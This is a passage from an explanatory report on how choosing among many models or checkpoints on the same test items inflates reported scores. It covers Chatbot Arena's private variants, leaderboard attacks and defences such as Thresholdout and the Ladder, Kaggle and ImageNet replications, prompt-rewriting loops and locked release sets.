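Within a session, none of the rise clearly carried over to the other clips. The very early, half-trained checkpoints in the larger sets do not fully explain this. When Suo and colleagues left out the first 15 checkpoints, the graph network's score rose by 4.58 points on the clips used to choose the checkpoint and changed by −0.07 on the others. Across sessions, between 30% and 55% of the graph network's rise carried over.

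The two designs also differ in the amount of training data and in how the researchers scaled the signals, so Suo and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. One plausible explanation is that a person's recordings change from session to session and some checkpoints perform better than others after the change. Choosing from more checkpoints would then turn up ones that really are better. Within a session, the checkpoints may have differed little in true performance.

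Group size probably mattered too. Each group had only three clips in the same-session design and between five and twelve in the new-session design. Every clip yields many short stretches of signal to classify, but these are not independent, so a checkpoint that suits one of three clips gets a large advantage on the whole group.

The gains that survived on held-back clips are real for clips from the same session, but they may not extend to the next one. The clips used to choose checkpoints and the held-back clips all came from one new session, so the choice relied on labeled recordings from that session. When the researchers made the choice on a separate validation session instead, widening it from five to 80 checkpoints brought no clear improvement in any of the six new-session cases.

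### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also distort public rankings. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site under anonymous labels and could then publish the score of just one. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

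*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues could not measure the inflation in Meta's or Google's results because the variants' scores were private, so they ran a simulation. They gave a family of variants an average rating of 1,200, tested increasing numbers of them, up to 50, and recorded the highest rating each time. Their paper gives two incompatible summaries of the result. In one passage the gain is about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20.

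*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to this simulation, objects that the gain depends entirely on the assumed spread between ratings. Its own simulation of identical submissions produced negligible differences even with 50 variants, and an effect about ten times smaller than the one Singh and colleagues reported. Their simulation used variants that differ in true quality, so a company that publishes the best one really does publish a better model. Identical submissions show only the gain due to luck, which is the part that inflates the rating.

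Singh and colleagues then ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without disclosing that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company could have moved up four places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better result. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but that gap may include a real difference in quality.

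These margins allow a rough estimate of the inflation from testing 27 variants. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average. The published model would then appear to win 53% of comparisons with an equally good rival, instead of the true 50%. An extra 22 points is far less than 100, but easily enough to change a model's position near the top of a crowded ranking.

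The size of the inflation depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models and no ties, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 for 1,000 votes and 3.5 for 10,000. With 10,000 votes per variant, the best of 27 would be rated only about 7 points too high. The disagreement over whether the effect is large or negligible is therefore partly about how many votes each variant had when the company made its choice.

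### Arena's reply and its current policy

The Arena team first answered that it published only the score of the model a company released, so nobody could just report the highest score from testing. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had already promised to list only publicly available models. But a company that sees all its private scores can release the variant that scored highest, and the published score will then still be the highest one. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made the same objection on his blog.

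LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes a stronger argument, that selection bias disappears quickly because visitors keep voting after a model's release. Those votes played no part in the choice of model, so their random error is as likely to lower the rating as to raise it. Until that response, however, Arena had listed a model once it had 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, including those the company had used to choose which variant to release. At 2,000 votes, the best of 27 equal variants would be rated about 16 points too high. After 8,000 new votes, that would fall to about 3 points.

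New votes eventually solve this part of the problem, but the ranking gets the most attention at launch, before those votes arrive. According to The Decoder, the team also disputed that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage. It does bring one on average when the variants are equally good and the rating includes the votes used to choose among them.

New votes can correct the rating only if they go to the model that the public receives. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had ranked was a different model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that April, Arena said the ranked version was customized to optimize for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then entered the publicly downloadable version separately.

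Arena's current policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, deals with both problems. A company must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ, or if the model is not public within two weeks of its score. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing counts as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

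The policy still lets companies test several variants, each with at least 1,000 votes, and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Without either measure, a reader cannot tell whether a preliminary score is the only one or the best of 27, and so cannot correct it for selection. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep the companies it ranks satisfied. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million.

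### What makes the inflation small or large

The widest survey of selection effects, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), covers 2,047 datasets, typically with about 1,900 rows each. It compared procedures that used test results to choose a model with procedures that did not, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Picking the best of 5 model configurations by test score raised the reported AUC by 0.022, the best of 10 by 0.040 and the best of 19 by 0.044. Training a random forest (a model that combines many randomized decision trees) with different random seeds and keeping the best result raised it by 0.012 for 5 seeds and 0.026 for 100.

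In these two experiments the gain grew with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly, as the theory predicts. In a third, where Roth chose between whole algorithms, the gain stayed at 0.013 whether there were 1, 5 or 11 candidates.

According to Roth, extra algorithms add almost nothing because the algorithms make such similar errors. Similar errors do slow the growth, but with a single algorithm there is nothing to choose, so some other difference between the two procedures must have produced the gain of 0.013. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a team can safely compare many algorithms on one test set.

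The gain from picking configurations is also partly real, because the best of ten configurations is usually better than the random one used in Roth's honest procedure. To separate luck from real improvement, Roth assumed that different seeds produce equally good models, so any gain from choosing among seeds is luck. By this estimate, luck made up 88% of the gain from picking configurations in datasets of 2,000 rows, 10% at 10,000 rows and 8% at 100,000.

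The exact percentages are doubtful. Roth ran two experiments on choosing the best of ten seeds, which gave gains of 0.045 and 0.016, and the estimate relies on the one with the larger gain. The gain from seeds also fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, when the square-root rule would predict about 0.037, and the larger size used a different group of datasets. As one would expect, though, the gain from picking the best seed can be mostly inflation on a small test and mostly real improvement on a large one.

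The number of independent items also explains much of the variation in inflation among the other studies. Orcetra's test sets had a median of about 6,000 rows, and the inflation was 0.27 points. The fine-tuning runs typically used 660 items and had inflation of 1.3 points. Inflation was at least 7.5 points for the graph network in the same-session EEG study, which had three clips in each group. That study also had the most checkpoints, but going from 11 candidates to 80 raises the expected excess by only about half.

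The fine-tuning result gives a rough estimate for the team with 50 checkpoints and 200 development items. Having 50 checkpoints instead of the 11 in a typical run from that study multiplies the expected excess by about 1.4, and having 200 items instead of 660 multiplies it by about 1.8. If the team's checkpoints are otherwise similar, its winning score will be about 3 points too high, which is between the formula's results for correlations of 0.9 and 0.5.

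## When earlier scores steer the next candidate

The estimate of 3 points assumes that the team saves all 50 checkpoints before it scores any of them. Most teams instead look at the scores, change the training data or the learning rate, train again, and score the new checkpoints on the same 200 items. With this adaptive reuse, chance results on those items affect which candidates the team creates, as well as which one it picks.

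Feedback can make the inflation much worse because it lets a team accumulate many small chance gains. Suppose the team tries 20 additions to its training data, none of which improves the model, and each moves the development score by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If the team keeps only the highest-scoring addition, it can expect a false gain of about 1.9 points. If it keeps every addition that raised the score, it will keep about ten, with an average false gain of 0.8 points each. If those gains add up, the total false gain is about 8 points.

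### A vote among random answer sheets

Gains from real changes rarely add up so neatly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the luck provably accumulates. The paper studies competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for test items whose answers the organizer keeps secret, then see their scores on a public ranking.

If someone fills in 200 answer sheets for the same 1,000 yes-or-no items by tossing a coin for every answer, each sheet has a true score of 50%, and its measured score has a standard error of 1.58 points. On average, a measured score is about 1.26 points above or below 50%. If they then reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, a score of 49% becomes 51%, and the 200 sheets average about 51.26% on these items.

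The last step is to combine the sheets by majority vote. On any one item, each sheet has a 51.26% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average, about 102.5 of the 200 votes will be correct, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The majority is right when more than 100 votes are correct, which has a probability of about Φ(2.5/7.1), or 64%. The combined sheet therefore appears 64% accurate on the 1,000 items, though it would score 50% on any other items.

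For k sheets and n items, the same calculation gives

apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2/π) × √(k/n)),

and while k is much smaller than n, the excess over 50% is close to √(k/n)/π. The table compares the vote with simply picking the best of the same random sheets.

| Random sheets scored on 1,000 items | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 50 | 53.6% | 57% |
| 200 | 54.3% | 64% |
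| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

Going from 200 sheets to 1,000 raises the score of the best single sheet by less than a point and the score of the vote by 15 points. The attack needs only one round of feedback, because the attacker can write all the random sheets in advance and only the final sheet depends on their scores.

The published version of the attack discards the sheets that score below half instead of swapping their answers. Combining the roughly 100 remaining sheets by vote gives a score of about 60%. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 items, so rounding to whole percentages would not stop it. In a simulation with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score, the combined sheet scored well above chance on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

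Developers average the weights of checkpoints that scored well, and they keep each setting that raised the score. Both practices combine candidates based on scores that partly reflect luck.

### How many items repeated questions need

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) treat each score as the answer to a question about the whole population of items. They ask how many items are needed for all k answers to be within τ of the truth with high probability.

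If someone fixes the candidates in advance, the answer follows from a standard bound. The chance that one score misses by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²n), so the chance that any of k scores does is at most k times that. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure rate δ gives

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

For an error of at most 5 points and a failure rate of 5%, 50 candidates need 1,520 items and 1,000 candidates need 2,120. (This is a guarantee for every candidate at once, so it asks for more than the averages in earlier sections did.)

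With feedback, the last candidate depends on all the scores before it. Each score on n right-or-wrong items can take n + 1 values, so even a fixed procedure could lead to any of (n + 1)^(k−1) different candidates, as Mania and colleagues point out. The guarantee has to cover all of them. Replacing k with that number in the formula turns the logarithm into roughly k ln n, so the number of items needed grows in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors.

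The vote attack comes close to this bound, so the bound reflects a real problem and not merely a weak proof. Keeping the vote's inflation below 5 points takes about 2,000 items when there are 50 sheets and about 40,000 when there are 1,000. Dwork and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an analyst looks at the data to choose the sign of each of k pure-noise measurements, then adds them up. The apparent signal is √(2/π) × √(k/n), the same expression as in the vote.

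| How the questions arise | How the organizer answers | Items needed, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Exact scores | log k / τ² |
| Each may depend on all earlier answers | Exact scores | k / τ², apart from logarithms |
| Each may depend on all earlier answers | Scores with independent noise added | √k × (log k)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2) |
| In r rounds, each using the answers to earlier rounds | Exact or corrected scores, by a special procedure | r × log k / τ² |

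Adding noise to the scores can make them more trustworthy. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person in it. The noise ensures that changing a single test item would hardly change the probability of any published score. Anything the analyst derives from those scores, including the next candidate, therefore also depends very little on any single item, so it cannot fit the particular items closely.

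If the organizer adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each of the 200 scores, the attacker will often swap sheets that were better left alone. The average lead of the sheets then falls from 1.26 points to 0.38, and the vote attack scores 54% instead of 64%. The attacker would need 11 times as many sheets to get back to 64%. But honest contestants also see scores that are typically off by 5 points, which are useless for choosing between two checkpoints a point apart.

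Other methods in the paper can in principle answer a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with n, the number of items, but they take too much computing to be practical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can handle more than about n² adaptive questions from an analyst who is trying to make it fail.

### Thresholdout

In a follow-up, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, present an algorithm that adds noise only when necessary. Thresholdout stands between the analyst and a protected set of items, the holdout. The analyst also has a training set to use freely. For each candidate, the algorithm works as follows:

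1. Compute the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, with a little random noise added to the threshold, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score with noise added, and subtract one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

If overfitting hasn't inflated the training scores, the analyst learns only that they agree with the holdout scores, which reveals very little about the holdout data. The analyst can therefore ask very many questions, as long as only a few reach step 3.

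The researchers tested this on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, took the 500 strongest and combined them in a vote. Because the labels were random, no predictor could be more than 50% accurate, yet the ordinary holdout gave an accuracy above 63%. When the analyst could use the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second test with 20 informative attributes, the analyst still found a good predictor, so Thresholdout had not hidden the real pattern.

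The formal guarantee requires far more holdout data than most teams have. The theorem requires about 55 million holdout items to answer 100 questions with an error of at most 5 points, a failure rate of 5% and a budget of 10. Testing 100 candidates fixed in advance, with the same error and failure rate, would require about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues say that they did not intend these constants for direct use, and they used much looser settings in their own experiment. The method worked there, but the proof does not cover those settings.

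With T at 4 points, as in the experiment, Thresholdout also rarely helps a team choose between similar checkpoints, because it usually repeats the training score whenever the two sets agree to within 4 points. And a language model often does much better on examples it trained on than on new ones, in which case nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The theorem allows any first guess in place of the training score, so a team could use its development score instead and use up the budget only when the development set had become misleading.

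### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt set themselves the easier task of accurately scoring only the best submission so far, which is all a competition needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission's score with the best published score. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again, so the contestant learns nothing about how far short the submission fell.

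This method protects against overfitting because the published score can rarely change. With a margin of 5 points, it can rise at most about 20 times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions arrive. This greatly reduces the number of possible histories, so the guarantee has to cover far fewer candidates. For k submissions scored on n items, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions matters only through its logarithm, but because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many items instead of the usual four. The constants are again large. By the counting in the proof, 200 submissions with a margin of 5 points need about 43,000 items to keep the best score within 10 points of the truth.

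In practice the Ladder did better than that. Blum and Hardt tried a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best. They adapted the vote attack to it by combining only the sheets that had raised the published score. On 4,000 items, the resulting bias was no larger than one would expect from the best of the random sheets. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. The competition had shown almost no overfitting, so this was a weak test of the protection, but it does show that the Ladder can be used in an honest contest without distorting the ranking much.

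A team using the Ladder would miss most small improvements. If two checkpoints disagree on 24 of the 200 development items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.4 points. A checkpoint that is truly one point better would then clear the margin only about 28% of the time, while one that is no better would still clear it 16% of the time.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one contestant holds several accounts, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to a team whose engineers each track their own best score and then compare results. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another vulnerability, which leads to severe overfitting when the public test set is small. That is also when a team would most want protection.

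### New test sets for old benchmarks

By the worst-case theory, the best-known public tests should have become unreliable long ago, because researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same photographs for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people labeling the images.

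Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows an early convolutional network (the standard design for images at the time) and the highest-scoring model for each test.

| Test | Model | Original score | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Early network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
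| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early network | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The pattern of these drops is evidence against overfitting. Later models came out of more years of tuning on the original images, so overfitting should have made their scores drop more than those of early models. Instead, their scores dropped less. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was 1.11. The order of the models also hardly changed.

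Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder, and they have good evidence for ImageNet. They asked workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, then built three test sets from the same pool according to how many workers had picked each image. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that most resembled the original, 3.2 points lower on the second, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers picked most often. A seemingly minor choice about which correct images to include therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

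A slope above 1 does not rule out overfitting, because a harder test spreads out models that were all close to 100%, and that could hide a small loss. Recht and colleagues found that the scores fit a straight line better after they converted each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100%. On that scale, the gain from the early CIFAR-10 network to the best one is 0.94 on both the old and the new images. The gain from AlexNet to the best ImageNet model is 0.79 on the old images and 0.74 on the new. Almost all the progress was real, though the ImageNet figures leave room for a little overfitting. The researchers note that their method cannot detect a loss that is the same for every model.

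### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random, so neither part should be harder than the other. The public part determines the ranking during the competition, and the private part decides the winners. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found very little overfitting. Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle in 2014 as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting.

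In 34 of these competitions the score was accuracy. For most of them, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. The five with larger gaps each had an obvious flaw. One had not split its data at random, one had taken all its recordings from seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues cautiously suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

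The best entries showed signs of mild overfitting. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of the 24,532 submissions scored about a point higher on the public part than on the private one. In the four most popular competitions scored on accuracy, gaps too large to be explained by chance were more common among top entries than among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if contestants had gradually adapted to the public items. With test sets this large, however, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

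Contestants can still overfit to the public score if they tune hard enough against it. In a 2014 challenge to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together over a Kaggle competition, although both can vary a lot. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, ranks the agents against private scores because some human entries had overfitted to the public ones.

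Kaggle's record may be too encouraging for a team with its own development set. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and its contestants have a strong reason not to chase the public score because they know the prize depends on unseen items. A developer who reports the development score doesn't have that reason.

### Why the damage was small

The large test set explains part of the result. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 items, and even a deliberate vote attack with 1,000 submissions on that many yes-or-no items would gain only 4.5 points. But size can't explain all of it. In the insurance competition, 24,532 random submissions on the 59,657 public items could have inflated a yes-or-no score by nearly 20 points if one person had controlled them all. The actual inflation was about one point.

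Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so testing another one adds less chance of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues calculate that their ImageNet models were similar enough to let researchers test about four times as many without making the measured scores less accurate. That figure applies to models chosen in advance. They prove that similarity can also help when earlier scores influence later models, but the proof requires a further condition on which models could result.

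Another explanation is the number of possible answers. In the vote attack, a wrong yes-or-no answer reveals the right one, whereas a wrong label for an ImageNet photograph rules out only one of a thousand categories. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that more categories mean less overfitting, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) tightens their bounds. Their theory assumes an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the answers. A good model has usually narrowed each item down to a few plausible answers, which weakens the protection.

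Finally, people use feedback much less cleverly than an attacker would. Blum and Hardt suggest that a researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the old best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Mania and colleagues cite Zrnic and Hardt, who prove better guarantees for analysts who cannot make full use of old results. All of these explanations may be partly right, and Recht and colleagues found little in their own data to favor one over another.

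Selection overfitting is a greater concern when the search is automated. A program can keep every past score, run continuously and combine whatever worked, and its developers may give it a small test to save money.

### Self-improvement loops

The October 2026 study by Hu and Tang measured what happens when earlier scores steer the next candidate. In each generation, a language model receives its current instruction and four examples of its failures, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores all four on a fixed selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction by any margin, a rule called greedy acceptance. Twenty generations produce 80 candidates, all scored on the same items.

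Hu and Tang wrote down their main hypotheses before running the experiment. They tested two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on TREC, GSM8K and Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages by purpose. They used four combinations of model and task, and ran each arrangement eight times. The failure examples came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They measured held-out accuracy on another 600 items that played no part in the loop.

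The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection items than on the held-out items when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Using the larger set reduced the gap by about 15 points in three of the four settings and by 10.5 points in the fourth, Banking77, where the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. A loop's own scores can also rise without a gain on held-out items. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points lower than at the start, a change that could easily be chance.

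Larger selection sets sometimes produced better instructions too. On TREC, increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, set size made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

These gaps are large, but there is no sign that feedback made them larger than a single selection of the best candidate could have. If accuracy is near 50%, the best of 80 equally good candidates with independent errors would score about 30 points too high on 16 items. The rewrites did not meet these assumptions, because their errors were related and many were plainly bad. In earlier runs, after the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

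Later choices also added less inflation than the first. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites adopted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by the formula for a single choice. When a later rewrite replaced one that the loop had already selected, the overstatement was 5.2 points, against a prediction of 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in, in which an instruction that won partly by luck has a score that is hard to beat, so it blocks many lucky successors. It may also block some that are truly better, but the study could not establish how often.

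### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets in so much luck, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before each change. Hu and Tang tried three ways of doing so with 16 selection items:

- A significance test (McNemar's test, at the 5% level) accepted a rewrite only if it won clearly more of the discordant items than it lost.
- Select-then-confirm picked the best rewrite on half the items and adopted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.
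- A "Bayes gate" discounted each measured gain, using a pilot run to estimate how often rewrites really help.

None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Averaged over the four settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance in held-out accuracy (95% interval for the difference, −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it (standard error 1.2). Either could be about as good as greedy acceptance but is unlikely to be much better.

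The significance test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 behind for the larger. This is unsurprising with 16 items, because a rewrite must win at least five more items than it loses to reach the 5% level, a measured gain of at least 31 points. Most real improvements are smaller than that, so the loop rejected them.

The calibrated rules did help with single decisions on fresh items, mostly by accepting fewer changes. Over a whole run on reused items, lock-in may already keep the greedy loop from accepting many changes, so a stricter rule would have less effect. The experiments used short instructions and small models, so the result may not carry over to a team choosing among training checkpoints. Still, it is a good reason not to expect a stricter acceptance rule to make up for a tiny test.

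Loops that start from a good instruction more closely resemble a team improving a finished assistant. To test these, Hu and Tang used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and first ran four loops for each task and set size. With 16 items, the apparent gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but accuracy on the held-out items fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the apparent gains were much closer to the real ones, at 5.4 points compared with 4.3 on TREC and 3.3 compared with 1.8 on Banking77. Runs that the researchers added after seeing these results showed the same pattern.

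With a fixed budget, a program can try fewer candidates if the selection set is larger. In long runs of GEPA, the instruction-rewriting program, the version with 16 validation items found 91 candidates on TREC and the version with 256 found only 9. Their real gains were about the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but scores on the smaller set overstated the gain by 26.5 points, while scores on the larger set did not overstate it. MIPROv2, another such program, chooses from a pool of instructions that stays largely the same whatever the size of the set. There the larger set led to a better choice on TREC, with a gain of 11.4 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller set.

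Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and the one reached after 19 generations on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates. Measuring the gain on these unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused items.

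## Development sets and locked release sets

The 64 unused items gave Hu and Tang an unbiased measure because no score on them had influenced the loop. To get the same kind of evidence about a release, a team has to reserve items early and not use them in any decision until it has settled on a candidate.

### What each set may change

A development set and a locked set can contain the same kind of items, but they differ in how the team may use the results. The team may use development scores to change anything, including the training data, the prompt, when training stops and which checkpoint it chooses. It may use scores on the locked set only to decide whether one frozen candidate passes.

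Developers often use a test set for development without noticing. Baygin and colleagues point out that items used to decide when to stop training are development data, "whatever it is called". Items are also development data if they help to set a classification threshold, or if somebody reads their failures before changing the system.

Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *TREC Deep Learning Track*, show the division of labor on a single training run. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search software. They trained a model to rank documents for search queries, saved 32 checkpoints and scored them all on about 5,200 development queries and on two small test sets, with 43 queries from 2019 and 45 from 2020. Checkpoint 31 had the best development score, so its test results are the ones to report. Checkpoints 27 and 28 did better on the test sets, but publishing either would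 mean choosing on the test items. (Choosing on the 2019 queries and reporting on the 2020 ones would be legitimate.)

Following the rule sacrificed little performance here, because checkpoint 31 was close to the best on both test sets. Breaking it could have produced a false finding. On the 2019 queries, the difference between checkpoints 27 and 28 was statistically significant (p = 0.008), although they differ only in when training stopped. Thirty-two checkpoints make 496 pairs, and if all were equally good, about four pairs would still show a p-value that small.

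The development labels in this example were much cruder than the test labels. Most development queries had one document marked relevant, while assessors had graded at least 200 documents per test query on average, using a four-point scale. Selecting with the crude labels still yielded a good checkpoint. A team may therefore be able to choose checkpoints with a large, cheaply labeled set and reserve careful labeling for a small locked one, though one training run is weak evidence for a general rule.

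### Hard cases

If an engineer reads the locked items that a candidate failed, the candidate's score remains valid, because the team finalized the candidate before anyone read the items. But those items become development items for the next candidate, even if the engineer adds none of them to the training data, because knowing that most failures involved dates, for example, will influence what the team changes. Sometimes the team should read them anyway. If the assistant gave dangerous medical advice on a locked item, fixing the fault matters more than keeping the set locked.

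Keeping the people who read the test items separate from the developers limits overfitting. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* describes red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behavior, by specialists outside the development team who pass on only high-level findings. These findings reveal less than the test items would, but they still influence what the developers do next.

**The team learns only whether the candidate passed or failed.** If it stops at the first pass, then before its fifth attempt it has seen only four fails, so it can't use the results to search for a lucky candidate as it could with exact scores. But every attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so each one still counts as a use of the set.

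If the team retrains a failed candidate, even for a few steps, the result is a new candidate and the old locked score does not apply to it. If the team aimed the retraining at weaknesses it found from the locked score, a second score on the same items is a development score. Changes that seem harmless, such as averaging the weights of several checkpoints or compressing the model, also create a new candidate. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about refitting a chosen model on all the available data. The team should finish any averaging, compression or refitting before it opens the locked set.

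**Someone finds a scoring bug after the set is open.** The team may correct the bug, since the candidate has not changed, but it must check the items marked correct as well as those marked wrong. Suppose the candidate scored 86% on 200 items, and the scoring code marked four correct answers wrong and four wrong answers correct. Someone who checks only the 28 failures will find four errors and raise the score to 88%. Someone who checks all 200 items will find all eight errors, and the score will stay at 86%.

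People tend to look for bugs when a score disappoints them, so checks can easily become one-sided. Google reports in its model card that staff reviewed the responses its automated safety tests had flagged, and that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This kind of review can find false alarms, but only a check of unflagged responses can find violations the tests missed. After correcting a bug, the team should rescore every model in the comparison and keep the original scores.

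### Dividing the items by source

The team in the running example has 400 items to divide. A random split works badly if items come in families, such as five questions about one contract or the same request in different words, because members of a family will end up in both sets. Suppose half the locked items have a near-copy in the development set, and the winner's development score is 3 points too high. The winner will tend to be lucky on the copies too, so its locked score will be about 1.5 points too high.

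To prevent this, the team should assign each document, customer or question template entirely to one set. Baygin and colleagues advise grouping items by whatever will be new when people use the system. In their constructed teaching example, 30 people each supply 20 segments of a brain recording. A classifier scores 97.0% when segments from the same person appear in both sets, and 71.0% when all of a person's segments are in the same set.

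As in Miller's reading test, families also reduce how much a set can tell the team. If each source supplies m items on average, and the results on items from one source have correlation ρ, then N items carry roughly as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 200 locked items from 40 documents, with five items per document and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about 91.

Test answers can also leak in ways that no search for duplicates would find. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), by Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of them at Kaggle, describes cases from more than a decade of competitions. In a competition to find artificial alien signals in radio data, the organizers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals also had lower numerical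 precision than the background, which was enough to identify them. In an earthquake prediction competition, a few teams found a published paper that described the test data. Other organizers had failed to secure old versions of their private data.

### Checking for overlap with training data

The team also has to search the training data for the locked items, including reworded copies. Public items are a poor choice for a locked set. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test datasets.

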